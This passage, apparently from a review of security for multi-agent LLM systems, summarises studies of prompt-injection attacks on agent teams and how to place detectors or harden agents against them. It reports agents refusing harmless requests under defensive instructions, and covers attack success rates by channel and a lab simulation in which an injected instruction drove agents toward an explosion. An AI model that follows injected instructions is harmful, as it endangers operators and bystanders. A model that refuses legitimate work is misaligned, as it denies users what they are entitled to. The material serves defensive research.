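Suppose the operator of the software team can harden one agent, thresholds are random, and the attacker can enter at the Browser or at Intake. The table shows the average number of agents that end up compromised.

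| Hardened agent | Entry at Browser | Entry at Intake | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the Planner | 2.67 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| Always the Retriever | 1.00 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Planner 57% of the time, Retriever 43% | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

The random plan is better than either fixed one because it gives the attacker no reason to prefer one entry point over another. It works only if the operator can redraw the choice often enough to keep it secret, which is easy with a monitor that can move between channels but harder if the operator must replace an agent's model to harden it.

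Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, analyse a similar contest in ordinary computer networks. The defender places a fixed number of intrusion detectors, and the attacker tries to reach a critical machine before the next inspection. If the attacker takes a route of L steps with no detector on it, the chance of success is

Pr(N ≥ L),

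where N is the random number of steps that the attacker has time for. An attacker who knows where the detectors are therefore takes the shortest open route, and the defender tries to make that route long. In the software team, the shortest route from the Browser to the Deployer has three steps and runs through the Retriever and the Writer. A detector at the Writer would force the attacker to take a route of four steps through the Planner. That delay is worth something even though it does not cut the attacker off.

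Finding the best detector placement against a fully informed attacker is NP-hard, so Kouam and Rass formulate it as an integer program. They also consider attackers who know nothing about the placement or have only probabilistic beliefs about it, and suggest that defenders could plant misleading signs of where the detectors are. They allow only fixed placements because they think companies would find random ones hard to implement. Their analysis supports planning for an informed attacker but does not test whether randomising would help.

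An attack's success depends on what the attacker can reach as well as what the attacker knows. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks on internal channels usually did the most damage, succeeding about 70% of the time in the ring, but they require control of an internal agent or of the connection itself. Outsiders could more easily write to the customer-facing agent or change records that the database agent reads, but attacks on these channels succeeded only 5% to 18% of the time. False database reports did more harm than false customer messages, because the other agents treated the reports as facts.

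When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to reachable channels and protected the channel MESA ranked highest, the attacker's success rate fell from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub network and from 5% to 3% in the chain. It did not change in the ring, hybrid or fully connected networks. Exposure therefore matters when choosing which channels to protect, as it does when choosing which agents to harden.

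### What it costs to harden agents

Choosing which agents to harden is worth the trouble only if hardening all of them costs too much. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured one such cost. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction designed to end in an explosion. They compared four defences, each of which they gave to every agent:

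- Passive instructions told the agents to watch for suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told them to warn each other.
- A passive vaccine put a false memory into each agent's history, in which it had received a malicious request and ignored it.
- An active vaccine put in a false memory of refusing such a request and alerting other agents.

A separate test measured how often agents followed unusual but harmless instructions. The table gives averages over five models, from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-4o.

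| Defence | Runs with no explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented about half of the explosions but made the agents much less cooperative. The effect was extreme in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, where active instructions stopped every attack in 36 runs but reduced acceptance of harmless requests from 92% to 17%. On average, the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation, and the active vaccine prevented explosions at least as well as the instructions did.

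The results behind these averages differed widely between models. Passive vaccines made no difference for GPT-4o mini, whose laboratory exploded in half of the runs with or without them. Both kinds of instruction seemed to make GPT-3.5 less safe, reducing the share of runs without an explosion from 86% to 72% with one and 67% with the other. With 36 runs per condition, that drop could be partly chance, but an operator should still check that a defence works on an agent's model before counting that agent as hardened.

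The loss of cooperation would compound along a route. Suppose an unusual but legitimate request has to pass through three agents, each of which independently decides whether to let it through, at the average rates in the table. With no defence, the request gets through 66% of the time. If one agent has passive instructions, the rate falls to 40%, and if all three do, to 14%. So even an operator with an unlimited budget would have a reason to harden only the agent in the best position. The active vaccine removes this reason, and hardening every agent is then the simpler policy.

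The test may overstate how much the defences harm everyday work, because it used deliberately strange requests. Peigné and colleagues call it a proxy and suggest measuring how well the whole team performs instead. The models are also old, and the attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defences.

Every agent received the same defence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit would remain if only some of them had it. Active defences might also protect undefended agents, because defended agents send out warnings. Peigné and colleagues describe one run in which the first agent obeyed the malicious instruction, but the agents it wrote to became suspicious and alerted the others. The agents that received these warnings also had the vaccine, so it is unclear whether undefended agents would have listened.

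Deng, the technician agent that operates the laboratory's robot, was also an obvious candidate for selective hardening. Peigné and colleagues never sent the first malicious message to Deng, because they expected it to obey at once without passing the instruction on. Testing the system with only Deng hardened would have shown how much of the protection depends on the one agent that can carry out the harmful act.
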